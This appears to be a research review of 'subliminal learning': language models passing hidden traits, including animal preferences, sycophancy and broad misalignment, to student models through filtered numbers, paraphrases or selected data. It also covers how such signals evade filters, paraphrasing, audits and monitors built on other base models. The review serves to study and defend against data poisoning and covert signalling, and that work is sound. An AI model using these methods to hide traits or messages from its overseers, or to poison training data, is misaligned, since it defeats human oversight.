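Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) saying that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
2. Ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
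4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the teacher's system prompt.
5. Ask this student to name its favourite animal.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* that students of an owl-favouring teacher model chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. When Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to be broadly misaligned, students trained on its numbers also became misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. They found similar effects with code and written mathematical reasoning.

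Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the filter removed 23 to 38% of the number data and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining samples. This kind of filter excludes the word "owl" but not a choice of numbers that somehow suggests owls, so further controls are needed to rule that out.

### Four controls

Training on numbers might change a student model's favourite animal regardless of the teacher's preference. To check this, experimenters train a second student on numbers from a teacher without the trait. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) did this for five models. They measured the change in the probability that an answer begins with the target animal, averaged over several animals and over the course of training.

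| Model | Neutral teacher (points) | Teacher with the preference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | −0.2 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | +3.4 ± 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | +9.1 ± 4.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0 | +0.8 ± 0.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | +2.2 ± 1.4 |

Numbers from neutral teachers had almost no effect, so training on numbers does not by itself explain the change. The biased teachers had a clear effect in only three of the five models, and it was small in two of those. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also used neutral teachers, and found that animal preferences were passed on in all eight of its new training tasks.

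A teacher with a different trait of the same kind is a stricter control than a neutral teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 favourite colours and found that a student sometimes moved further towards a similar colour than towards its teacher's favourite. Comparing only with a neutral teacher would show that something was passed on, but not how specific it was.

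The second control uses a student built on a different base model from the teacher's. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect fell to almost nothing when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on data from GPT-4o. This is evidence against explanations that rely on associations most language models share. For example, a cat-loving teacher might write more nines because cats proverbially have nine lives, but Qwen has presumably read that too and could make the same connection. A failure across models is informative only if the student can learn the same trait from a teacher built on its own base model, and the table shows that some models hardly can.

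The third control puts the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) says that Cloud and colleagues could not identify the trait this way, or by asking another language model to judge the data. This result makes it unlikely that the numbers contain a clue that a model can find just by reading them. It is weaker evidence against a faint clue spread over all 10,000 samples, because a prompt usually holds far fewer.

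Finally, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each answer, which Hadley and Gultepe say destroyed the signal. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears, so a preference for certain numbers can't be the whole explanation. But shuffling both removes the teacher's original order and trains the student on an order the teacher would not have produced, and either change could prevent transfer.

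### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the teacher and student need to start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a version that takes four steps:

1. The teacher and student start with identical weights. Learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ.
2. This move slightly changes the teacher's outputs on other prompts, including requests for numbers. The change is approximately JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight.
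3. The student trains to match these outputs. Its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ.
4. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's move is Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖², which is a squared length and can't be negative.

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's move left the visible outputs unchanged. If the teacher's move was a training step towards the trait, the student also moves closer to the trait, whatever the data is about.

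An invented model with two weights, u and v, shows why a student that differs from its teacher may not pick up the teacher's trait. Both weights start at 0, the visible output is u + 2v, and the trait is u. The teacher learns the trait by raising u to 1, which also raises its visible output by 1. A student with the same output formula can match this with the smallest change to its weights by raising u by 0.2 and v by 0.4, so its trait rises by 0.2. If another student's visible output is 2v − u, the smallest change that matches the same data raises v by 0.4 but lowers u by 0.2, so its trait falls. In a real network, the effect of changing a weight depends on the starting weights, so training on the same text can push two networks in different directions.

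The theorem covers one small step and does not predict the size of the effect. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but a teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the original model. The theorem therefore applies to the main experiment only if a prompt acts much like a change in weights.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the explanation holds over many steps. The experiment used small networks with ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started with the same weights as the teacher and was trained only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognized 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

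In 78% of steps, the student's updates overlapped with the direction that improves digit recognition, but the average overlap was tiny (a cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction). When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlap wherever it was positive, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. But they left negative overlaps in place, so the remaining updates worked against digit recognition on balance. Removing both positive and negative overlaps would be a fairer test.

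Shared starting weights are not enough to pass on a trait if it barely changes the outputs the student copies. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, then had students with the same starting weights copy only the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits. In a narrow, fully connected network, the student made the error about 41% as often as its teacher, but almost none of the error passed on in convolutional networks, which process images in local patches. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a related limit for the spare-output experiment, in which the number of spare outputs acts as a bottleneck.

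To test the role of particular weights in language models, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The noise should have weakened transfer if the numbers carried ordinary associations, so the result suggests that much of the signal depends on accidental connections inside a particular model.

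### The few tokens that differ

An early explanation was that some number tokens share internal structure with animal names, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely. In 2025, Schrodi and colleagues found that traits still passed on when student models trained only on numbers without such a link, as *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains.

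Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different biases would predict different next tokens. If an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher agree on nearly every digit, but the first would write 7 where the second would write 3, that position is a divergence token. The researchers masked these positions so that the student did not train on them. Nief and colleagues report that the effect then disappeared, while *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that it mostly disappeared. Part of this result follows from the definition, because a position where all the teachers would write the same digit gives little information about which of them wrote it, so the more informative finding is how few positions matter.

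Blank and colleagues measured how the teacher's system prompt shifted its activations on average and found that training shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Adding the student's shift to the original model raised that model's preference for the animal. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the preference, and removing the shift from the teacher while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all transfer. Preferences for some animals never passed on, and for these animals the shift usually had little effect on the original model either.

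Hadley and Gultepe partly disagree. In Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, students' activations shifted in a similar way to the teacher's only when the experimenters had added that shift to the teacher directly. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without a matching shift. The two studies used different models and measured activations at different points in the text, which may explain the conflict.

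The effect depends heavily on the surrounding text, so it matters where one measures it. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using three system prompts, and tested each student under all three. The table shows how often the students' answers named a wolf.

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt (%) | Tested with no prompt (%) | Tested with ChatGPT prompt (%) |
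|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

It is fairest to compare students within a column, because the test prompt changes how often a model mentions wolves. The students trained with the Qwen and ChatGPT prompts stand out clearly when tested with those same prompts, but the student trained without a prompt hardly stands out when tested without one. An auditor who tested the first student without its training prompt would probably miss the trait.

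All these students were trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. Nief and colleagues and Blank and colleagues found no transfer when they updated all the weights. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose the method it uses, so it is unclear how far transfer is limited to LoRA.

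### Rewriting the data

Rewriting could mean changing the questions or the answers, and the results differ. Gisler and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues found less transfer after rewording the prompts given to the student. Yanagisawa and colleagues also reworded prompts, using mathematical reasoning as the training data, and found that traits still passed on in many cases. Both tests changed the context in which the student learned but left the teacher's answers, and any signal in them, intact.

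Gisler and colleagues tested whether wording alone can carry a trait. They told two copies of GPT-4.1 nano to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. One copy had a system prompt saying that it loved dolphins, and the other had no system prompt. After strictly checking that the meaning had not changed, they trained student models on each copy's paraphrases. Students trained on paraphrases from the copy with the dolphin prompt chose dolphins 19 points more often than the other students did. The difference was 11 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 points for owls, wolves and elephants.

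The effect was about as large when the sentences insulted the animal. Paraphrases of statements such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing" raised the preference for dolphins by 18 points. The significance tests account for variation between questions, but not between repeated training runs. Still, the neutral control makes it unlikely that frequent mentions of dolphins caused the increase.

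Rewriting was meant to remove a signal in the paraphrase tests of reasoning text, but here it introduced one. A company that cleans its training data with a biased model could therefore pass that model's bias to the student, at least if the two share a base model. Rewriting by an unrelated model should be a better defence against a signal tied to the teacher's weights, because the unrelated model replaces the teacher's choice of tokens with its own.

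Draganov and colleagues report that a teacher model's sentiment passed to unrelated models through ordinary language, even after another model had paraphrased every answer. However, some of their samples contain visible traces of that sentiment, such as British vocabulary in data meant to favour the United Kingdom. Such traces can survive paraphrasing, and any model that knows English can learn from them. The result shows that filters and paraphrasing can miss a bias, but not that a signal tied to particular weights can pass between models.

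Selected data raises the same issue. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) had a model select existing examples instead of generating new ones. From 740,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it chose 25,000 that fitted a sycophantic or malicious prompt. Training on them increased the trait in unrelated models. The selection as a whole can lean towards, say, agreeable answers even if no single pair looks suspicious, and that lean is a pattern in the ordinary meaning of the text.

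The dependence on a shared model seems to return when students are trained without text from a teacher. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained students on their own outputs, using scores from a judge with a hidden preference. The students sometimes picked up the preference, but the study detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the students'.

### How strong a claim the evidence supports

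For number sequences, the evidence is strongest for two of the five levels of claim, presence and use. Hu and colleagues measured how well Qwen predicted numbers it had written under an animal-loving prompt. The average loss was 0.410 nats per token with that prompt and 0.516 with Qwen's usual one. The difference is about 0.15 bits per token, so 100 tokens favour the animal-loving prompt by about 15 bits on average. Some of this difference may come from the prompt's general wording rather than the animal it names.

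A reader that can train inside the right model can extract the animal from the numbers, even though showing the numbers to a model reveals nothing. Hu and colleagues first trained a "soft prompt", a set of 128 adjustable vectors in place of a system prompt, to make Qwen predict the numbers better. They then asked Qwen to describe the soft prompt in words. The description named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs across four animals, while always naming the same animal would have been right in only five. Seven methods that searched for a written prompt without first training a soft prompt never named the right animal, including one that used GPT-5.4-mini to propose prompts.

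This method also recovered the animal from numbers written by Llama models, even though students trained on those numbers had barely acquired the preference. Changing how the students were trained, for example by adding meaningless tokens to their system prompt, then led them to acquire it. If a student does not pick up a trait, that is therefore weak evidence that the data did not contain it.

Comparisons with neutral teachers show that the signal exceeds a baseline, although the margin varies greatly between models and animals. Changing only the teacher's trait also changes the student, which is evidence that the student uses the signal. This causal evidence is stronger than most probing studies have, and the experiments that removed the teacher's internal shift or masked a few tokens support it.

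A student model can carry a trait that doesn't appear in its answers. Vo and colleagues passed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen, each a fresh copy trained on numbers generated by the previous one. The original teachers mentioned owls in 100% of answers, compared with 56% after one generation and 21% after ten. Without the usual system prompt, the last generation never mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction on every test question. Adding that shift to the original model made it mention owls even without the prompt. Two of the three chains came from teachers chosen because most of their output passed the filter, so the preference may fade faster in other chains.

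The claim that others can't read the signal needs the most care, because it depends on the reader's base model. Unrelated models didn't acquire the trait from the numbers or identify it, but any copy of the teacher's base model can recover it with enough training. The two don't need to agree on a code, since their shared weights serve as the key. In terms of the steganographic gap, a Sentinel built on the same base could learn what the Receiver learns, while one built on another base probably could not. An outsider with labelled samples from several teachers might also learn to tell their numbers apart, since the distributions differ, but would need the labels to know which pattern means owls.
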